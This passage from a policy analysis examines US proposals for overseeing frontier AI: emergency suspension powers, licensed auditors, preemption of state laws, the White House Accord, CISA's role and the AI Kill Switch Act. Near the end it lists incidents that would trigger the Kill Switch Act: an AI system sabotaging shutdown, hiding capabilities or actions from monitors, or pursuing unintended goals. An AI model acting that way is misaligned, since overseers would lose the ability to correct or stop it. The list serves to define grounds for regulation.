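Under Section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. An auditor who believes a model presents such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. Before that, the developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Violations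 cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for 10 years.

Anthropic got none of these protections in June. But under this bill, until a final order followed, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Commerce could therefore have imposed and lifted the same 18-day shutdown without a judge reviewing the evidence.

The meaning of "imminent" is also unclear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, any such risk that exists today would qualify, and the secretary could stop almost any model that is good at hacking. A court would probably require something closer to an emergency, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add nothing. Congress should clarify the definition before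 it is litigated.

Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they used another law for that purpose, the developer could sue immediately. Commerce might still defend an export-control letter by saying it was worried about foreign spies rather than a catastrophe.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with Commerce would review developers regularly, but Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to do so. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that requirement after June. Going to court needn't be slow, though, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. A reasonable compromise would let the Commerce secretary act alone for 14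 days and require a judge's approval after that.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators considered a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. In mid-September the text was still unpublished, and the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would get.

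Developers of the most advanced models would also owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of care covers dangers that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge decides that it did too little. Licensed audits could help, because a developer with good reports would have some evidence that it had been careful.

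The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify models. Government auditors would not depend on developers for their income, but Congress would have to fund them, and it has been unwilling to spend much on CAISI.

### State laws and preemption

Some states already have laws on frontier models. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on published safety plans, incident reports and registration. Much of the Frontier Act relies on the same measures.

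Two California bills addressed the oversight of AI auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 directed the state attorney general to designate private organizations to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defense in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

The Frontier Act would override many of these rules. Section 9 would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois and New York laws and California's SB 53 as examples of what the section targets.

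The technology industry wants one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is good for many AI laws but weak here, because the Frontier Act would require audits only of companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI.

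Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected on the same panel to a three-year ban on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Section 9 of the July bill has no end date.

Preemption under Section 9 also has no delayed start. Most duties of large developers would begin a year after enactment, and licensed audits would begin up to a year after the first suitable auditor gets a license. States could therefore lose their rules well before the federal ones replace them. Postponing preemption until the federal audits begin would be simple.

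### After the November elections

Neither bill had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a House hearing in November and a floor vote in December, Saxena reports. Instead, Trahan published a summary of a new version on November 19. The new version would let states keep laws that are more protective of the public than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and its full text was still unpublished ten days later.

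Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. It meets a third request in the September letter, that federal law set a minimum that states can exceed. Courts would then have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, Illinois could argue that its audits are stricter than the federal ones, while a developer could argue that they are only different.

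The Senate talks had stalled before the election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee vote before the election. By November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, though he will no longer chair the committee then.

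Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need Republican votes to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster, and far more to override a veto. In September, President Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* He would be more likely to sign a bill with Obernolte's name on it, which gives Trahan a reason to compromise on preemption.

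### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the Frontier Act, a developer would choose and pay its own licensed auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. An AI auditor might depend even more on its clients, since probably fewer than ten companies are big enough to need one.

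Fathom expects auditors to compete by improving their methods. They could also compete by being lenient, because their customers are the companies they examine. For the annual check on whether a developer followed its plan, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed auditors to the under secretary.

Licensed auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved that their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since a single claim could bankrupt them, but this immunity would cover even gross negligence. The main remaining penalty would be losing the license, and the under secretary might not discover a bad audit until after a disaster.

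There is good evidence that changing how auditors are hired and paid makes their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

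The under secretary could do the same with AI auditors, using fees from all the very large developers. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified firms, and repeating a test on a model takes more skill than measuring smoke. Still, the government could choose the auditor and set the fee, which would remove most of the incentive to please the developer. Congress should write this into the bill rather than leave it to the under secretary.

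### Too few auditors for cyber tests

Auditors would need security clearances as well as hacking skills to run cyber tests with NSA's classified benchmark. The bill doesn't provide for clearances or give auditors access to the benchmark. A comparable Defense Department program, which checks contractors' cybersecurity, has had a shortage of assessors. By late 2025 the department had authorized fewer than 100 private firms to assess tens of thousands of companies.

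AI auditing would need far fewer people because it has so few clients. The bill also lets an auditor hire specialist subcontractors but keeps the auditor responsible for their work. Most cyber tests don't require secrets, and government staff with security clearances could run the rest and give the auditor the results.

The bill's timetable makes a shortage of auditors more serious, because no developer has to hire an auditor until the under secretary has licensed one that can take on a client, and the audits will never start if nobody qualifies. Congress could set a date after which CAISI would do the audits if no private firm had a license, though CAISI would need money for that too.

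### Company practices and individual models

The bill defines an assessment as a review of a developer's plan, management, monitoring and safeguards. An auditor might find in May that a company has an excellent procedure for catching jailbreaks, and in June the company might still release a model with a jailbreak that the procedure missed.

The bill's supporters can fairly reply that auditors would do more than read documents. Auditors must propose tests to get a license, and developers must give them access to their systems. If a new model invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the auditor must report that within seven days. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

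The Frontier Act would not require anyone to test a new model before its release, and the regular reports could be six months apart. In that respect it is weaker than the American AI Security Act, which would send each covered model to NSA before release. Trahan could add a requirement that the auditor test every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities and file its findings before the release. An auditor already working inside the company, as some developers have offered to allow, could start testing during training and delay the release less.

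Reviewing company practices would still be useful because companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent an accident during that time, but an auditor who examines how the company secures and monitors those models might prevent one.

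## The case against a government gatekeeper

Some people with influence over American AI policy think no agency should have the power to hold back a model. The best known is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States could lose its lead if it created "an FDA for AI," a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them.

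Sacks has already shaped the rules. On May 21, Trump called off the signing ceremony for an earlier version of the June order after Sacks phoned him to object. Sacks had at first signaled that he could accept the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He then began to worry that voluntary review would become mandatory in practice and that future administrations would abuse it. Trump was more concerned that oversight could become a "blocker" while America was ahead, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reported. Citing Axios, Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, with the 30-day limit and the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

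The full argument has five premises. Holding back a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Foreign rivals use the delay to catch up. Officials know less about the models than the developers do, so they will often decide badly. They will also use their power over releases to help friends and punish enemies. Criminal law and lawsuits already deal with misuse, so the country loses little by having no gatekeeper.

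### Delay and defenders

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners in June, it objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners" (OpenAI). A hospital outside that group had to use an older model to look for flaws, while criminals kept using whatever they already had.

Reviewers also have a reason to be too slow. An official who approves a drug that kills people will be blamed, but delaying a good drug draws less blame because nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a stricter drug law passed in 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though new drugs also became rarer in countries without that law. An official reviewing AI models would have the same reason to delay releases.

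But attackers have to wait for the new model too. The delay hurts defenders mainly when attackers can get something equally good elsewhere, as Anthropic's tests suggested they could in the Fable 5 case. The limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and few hospitals could have found a flaw, obtained a patch and installed it in that time.

Anthropic also chose a longer delay voluntarily, keeping Mythos-class models from the public for about two months. In May, Sacks cited this restraint to argue that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*. If that delay was acceptable, a 30-day review can't be very harmful by itself. Sacks's better argument is that the review was unnecessary, but that depends on every developer being as careful as Anthropic was with Mythos.

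The June order gives the government 30 days to review a model before trusted partners get access, which delays the defenders who most need it. Officials could instead test the model while the partners start their repairs, which would also end NSA's head start.

### Competition with China

Sacks told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". The 90 days in the May draft would have used up a third to a half of that lead, while 30 days would use up a ninth to a sixth.

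Even that overstates the loss, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. The review would delay each release by a month, but the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next. The developer would lose a month of sales and learning from customers, which could slow its research somewhat.

The short American lead over Chinese developers also limits what a review can achieve. Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, so attackers could download a model similar to a new American one within six to nine months. Holding the American model back for longer than that would protect nobody, but a one-month delay could be worthwhile if defenders used it to repair their systems.

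### What officials know

The events of June give skeptics of a government gatekeeper some evidence. Anthropic reportedly worked with the government to find security flaws in Fable before its release, and officials did not object to the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. Three days after the launch, officials shut the model down over a jailbreak that Amazon had found. Quartz reports that when CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

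A reviewer that depends on the developer's staff may approve a product on their word. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI models to pass technical inspections as aircraft do, citing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example. But the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. It approved the plane without fully understanding a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Its approval gave passengers reason to think the government had checked the plane more thoroughly than it had.

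Still, people can find flaws in a model without knowing how to build a model. Amazon's researchers found one in Fable, and CAISI found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The NSA also knows things about foreign attackers that no developer does. Judging whether a flaw is serious enough to stop a release is harder, as the dispute over Fable showed. The skeptics therefore have a stronger case against letting officials decide whether a model is released than against letting them test it.

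### Favor and punishment

On the day Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "a step in the right direction". But he considered the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, 2026, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*). Officials also had security reasons, but Anthropic couldn't tell how much its other disputes with them had influenced the decision.

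Sacks fears that the next government will censor AI. In a podcast released four days after the Democrats won Congress in November, he predicted a federal AI department that would refuse to approve a model until its developer addressed officials' concerns about "disinformation and misinformation". He compared this to the pressure on social media companies during the COVID pandemic, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has called the Biden administration's pressure over content "unacceptable and wrong".

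The main bills don't match Sacks's prediction. Gottheimer's covers cyberattacks and weapons, and the Frontier Act covers mass casualties and very large property damage. An official who tests whether a model can break into a network has no reason to read its answers about vaccines. A statute could forbid reviewers to consider a model's political or medical opinions. It would be harder to stop an official from hinting that a model would pass review sooner if the company also changed something else.

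The courts might limit a licensing law as well. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before theaters could show them, because the theater had to go to court and prove its case with no assurance of a quick ruling. The Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a judge must decide promptly. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, an AI licensing law would probably need similar procedures.

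Sam Altman of OpenAI raised a narrower objection in June, writing that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). Another tester can repeat a safety test and show that the first result was wrong. It is much harder to show that officials put the wrong bank on a list of 20 partners, so officials can more easily use the list to do favors.

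Published criteria could answer most of this objection. The government could announce, for example, that any American hospital, bank or power company with a qualified security team is eligible for early access, and let the developer choose among them. Officials could still reject a customer with suspected ties to a foreign government, but they would have to give the developer written reasons. Published criteria for the tests and for stopping a release would also reduce the risk that Londoño described. Such criteria would not satisfy someone who objects to delay or fears losing to China, because even a fair review takes time.

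Opponents of licensing also have to explain why officials gained so much power without it. Sacks's clause was in force when the government approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Sacks was right in May that voluntary review could become mandatory in practice, which happened about five weeks later under the president he advises.

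Sacks also defended the Fable shutdown, so he evidently accepts that the government must sometimes stop a model. He could consistently argue that officials should act only after someone has shown a danger, and that developers should never need permission beforehand. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would come closer to that position. According to Freedom Bunker, it would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI product. Without a law like this, officials will probably keep using export controls.

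### Criminal law and liability

Section 4 of the June order makes AI-enabled hacking a priority for prosecutors. It cites three existing laws, which cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and mentions people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully (White House).

These laws help against criminals whom the police can reach. Many of the most damaging hackers live in countries that won't extradite them. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the WannaCry attack and others, and he has never stood trial. The intrusion law also generally requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle with a case where an AI agent broke into a system nobody had told it to enter.

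Sacks relies more on lawsuits against developers. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he argued in September that product liability and the market already discipline AI companies, and he told the companies to stop asking for an approval process that would replace liability. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to improve its safeguards before release, and no official has to choose which companies to trust.

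Government approval can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device protects its maker from many injury lawsuits. Congress could avoid this by stating that a developer can't use a passed review as a defense.

But American law doesn't yet give victims of AI-assisted hacking much of a claim against the developer. The federal computer intrusion statute lets some victims sue the intruder, but it doesn't allow suits over negligently designed software. Victims can try state law, where courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases. The developer can also argue that the hacker caused the harm, and the victim may never learn which model the hacker used.

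The European Union has gone further. Constantin notes that from December 9, standalone software counts as a product under its strict liability rules. Victims then don't have to prove negligence. But the rules compensate only individuals, so a company that lost a week's business in an attack couldn't claim. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, which may cost more than the developer can pay. Liability would be a useful addition to a release review, but using it instead of a review would leave most victims of a large cyberattack uncompensated.

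### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's main alternative to regulation. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

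The one-page document has four layers, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, and makes sure the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
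3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

Financial regulation uses a similar structure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires listed companies to maintain controls over their accounts and to have an audit committee on the board. It also created a body to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The Accord has no comparable inspection body or criminal penalty.

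The third layer is also weakly worded. Auditors check whether controls work "as intended," which means as the company intended, so a misuse filter designed to catch half of all attacks could pass by catching half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to delay releasing a dangerous model or to publish the auditor's findings.

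Still, the Accord may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when companies broke privacy promises. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one could face a similar case. The commission would find it harder to bring a case against a company that hired a lenient auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

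Two weeks before the Accord, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators could find problems during training, months before a government tester saw the model. The shorter wait before release should appeal to people who worry about competition from China.

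Sacks questioned whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was independent enough. But he told Bloomberg that he would support some transparency and audit standards if the auditors had no improper ties to AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). His position is fairly close to the Frontier Act's provision for licensed auditors, but without the government's power to stop a release.

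The developers can still limit or end an outside evaluator's access, the Associated Press noted in November (Broadband Breakfast). An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would have if companies chose their own evaluators.

Fixed-term contracts would help, especially if they let evaluators publish their findings and required the company to tell the government when it restricted access. The Accord contains no such terms, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. A company that dismissed its evaluator after a bad report might have to explain the decision only to its own board.

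## What CISA can contribute

Delaying a model's release by a month helps defenders only if they spend the month fixing their systems. CISA works with many of those defenders. It can order some to install patches and advise the rest, but it has no power over the release of a model.

### CISA's legal powers

CISA's strongest power is the binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey. On June 10, 2026, it issued BOD 26-04, which tells agencies how to decide what to patch first. They consider whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, and how much damage it could do. Agencies must fix the riskiest flaws quickly and can defer the others (CISA, 2026). In some cases, they must also check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch.

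Agencies consult CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, a public list that began in 2021, to find out whether attackers have used a flaw. Many companies also use the catalog to set their priorities, although no directive requires them to. AFCEA, a military communications association, quoted Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, as saying that CISA's authorities "only extend to the federal civilian executive branch".

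A directive can still affect private companies indirectly. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run federal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). To match the directive, FedRAMP (2026) made new rules on finding and fixing flaws in cloud services mandatory by December 7.

CISA also coordinates the disclosure of newly found flaws, under a statute cited in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. It checks a report, works with the software maker on a fix, and tries to have everyone involved publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions. CISA can't make a company write a patch, but if the company doesn't respond, CISA may publish the flaw after 45 days, which warns users but also shows attackers where to look. Since 2021, CISA has been able to subpoena internet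 providers to identify the owners of vulnerable devices it finds online.

Congress gave CISA a broader power in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which is not yet in effect. Companies in 16 sectors would have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA could subpoena a company that failed to report. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

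The law required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, and the rule was still under review in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Even then, the duty to report will generally fall on the victim. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital will have to tell CISA, but the agent's developer may not have to.

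These powers apply to agencies that run software and companies that suffer attacks. Planning to release a model does not bring a company under any of them. CISA could at most order civilian agencies not to use the model. The Department of Homeland Security did this in 2017 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. American companies could still buy the software until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned its sale under a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries.

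### Section 2 of the June order

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days, until July 2, to issue directives and guidance that would speed up the defense of civilian federal networks, expand programs that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others get such tools. The White House text names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should benefit, and the help could include access to covered frontier models.

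The order also directed the budget office to work with CISA and the National Cyber Director to see whether existing grant programs had money for AI vulnerability detection. It did not establish a grant program, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says it did.

CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days after Trump signed the order, so it had probably done most of the work beforehand. The clearinghouse for software flaws opened on July 14, twelve days late.

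The help for hospitals, banks and utilities has produced less. In its announcement of the clearinghouse, the White House (2026) promised defenders "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information", which falls well short of a working tool for a rural hospital. CISA encouraged operators to follow its directive voluntarily, and WaterISAC passed the recommendation on to water utilities in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*. A utility without security staff can't do much with that advice. MeriTalk reported that in November Representative Josh Gottheimer was still urging the administration to make sure local officials had up-to-date defensive tools.

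### Gold Eagle

CISA and the War Department support Gold Eagle, the White House's Treasury-led clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A senior official said that government and industry engineers would sort and fix the flaws, and that closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help find more. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect the data.

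A month later, CISA described a more modest Gold Eagle, software that would take in large numbers of AI-generated reports, check them and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Qualifying reports open a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE, and the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has long worked on such cases.

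In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), several security experts objected to the Treasury leading the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, said researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, but had neither with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, of the AI coding security company Corridor, said Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, and that the government should restaff the agency instead of creating something new.

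CISA would be a more natural leader for the clearinghouse than the Treasury, because the clearinghouse focuses heavily on open-source software, which every sector uses. CISA probably does much of the daily work already, since the reports go into its disclosure process. The Treasury does know the banks, some of which were among the first companies to use Mythos.

Companies also want to know what happens if they report a flaw. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share cyber threat information from some lawsuits and regulatory action, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A senior official told reporters in July that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Contracts with participants could replace some of the protection, according to Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

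### From a discovered flaw to a patch

Suppose that in the second week of an NSA review, an unreleased model finds 300 flaws in an open-source file-compression program. Federal agencies, banks and water utilities use products that contain the program.

NSA would first have to pass the flaws on. The order doesn't require NSA to send them to Gold Eagle, which National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats as separate from model review. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process might also let the government keep some flaws secret. The developer could report the flaws itself if NSA showed it the results, but no one is responsible for making sure that either of them reports the flaws.

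If the flaws reached Gold Eagle, it would check that they were real and remove duplicates. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about false reports were "probably a bit outdated" because organizations had become better at sorting them out. Duplicates are harder to catch because Gold Eagle can only compare the reports it receives. Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, and IBM with Red Hat have started separate coordination projects. The volunteers who maintain the compression program could hear about the same flaw from several of these projects, and no one is in charge of preventing that.

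CISA and CERT/CC would then contact the volunteers and the companies that use the program in their products. Moussouris warned in August that CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. According to a notice from CERT/CC, CISA has since planned to move its cases to its own new platform, VINCE-NT, and to require it for all reports to the agency after November 17. The platform may sort reports faster, but it doesn't add analysts. Some companies also might not be told, because there is no complete list of products that contain the program.

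The volunteers and companies who maintain the software would have to write the patches. Gold Eagle's engineers could help, but no agency can order anyone to do the work. A clearinghouse that lacks the processes to handle its reports is like "an organism without a digestive system", according to Luta Security. With 300 flaws to fix, the maintainers would have to start with the most dangerous and leave the rest unpatched for a while.

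Once a patch existed, CISA could order civilian agencies to install it, and the War Department could do the same for the military. A flaw that only a model under review has found would not be in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, so it would have to qualify for urgent repair under BOD 26-04 on other grounds, such as being easy to attack automatically. CISA could also issue an emergency directive if the threat was serious enough.

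Bank regulators could press the banks to install the patch, but most water utilities have no federal regulator that could do this effectively. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew it that year after several states and industry groups sued.

CISA would warn everyone else through public advisories, its regional staff and groups such as WaterISAC. These warnings need to go out quickly because attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version and can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes. Many organizations are slow to patch even when attacks have already begun. Organizations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38%, according to Verizon figures relayed by the security company Tenable.

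Finally, someone would have to tell NSA and the developer how many systems were still exposed, because that number affects how much a longer hold would help. Neither the order nor the Gold Eagle announcement assigns this task to anyone.

### CISA as lead reviewer

Unlike NSA, CISA has no use for an unpatched flaw, which gives it a clear advantage as a reviewer. It also sees which weaknesses criminals exploit in hospitals and local governments, and its teams test network defenses by breaking in with the owners' permission.

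But CISA would have to build a model-testing program while short of staff. It had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly 1,000 of them in the first half of that year, Axios reported. The administration also ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In early 2026, a partial shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security halted nonessential work. EDUCAUSE's *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations* cited the shutdown and staff cuts as reasons to expect further delay to those regulations. A similar interruption could cause a reviewer to miss a 30-day deadline.

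Money is a smaller problem. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for fiscal 2027, $77 million more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk. Their plan includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions and at least $5 million for AI-enabled security tests, though these tests are meant to protect civilian agencies, not to evaluate new models. CISA could pay for a testing center if Congress told it to, but it would compete with CAISI and the AI companies for the same few specialists.

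How much access CISA has to the models is also unclear. The official who said that Gold Eagle would use Mythos did not say whether CISA's own analysts could run it. The order directs CISA to help others get access to covered models but doesn't guarantee CISA access. CAISI already has testing agreements with five developers, and NSA has been using Mythos since spring. Making CISA the lead reviewer would mean repeating their work with fewer qualified people.

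### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress could instead give CISA a role in emergencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a shutdown bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would have the secretary of homeland security act through CISA's director. It would require the secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order.

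The bill covers companies that sell access to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the companies earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. CISA would update these definitions annually and require the companies to be able to cut off users or stop a model. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

Lieu's office said the secretary could act against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The text is narrower, because the secretary can issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

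- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A bad result in a release review would not be grounds for an order, because the bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would therefore not have been enough, at least until someone used it to cause serious damage.

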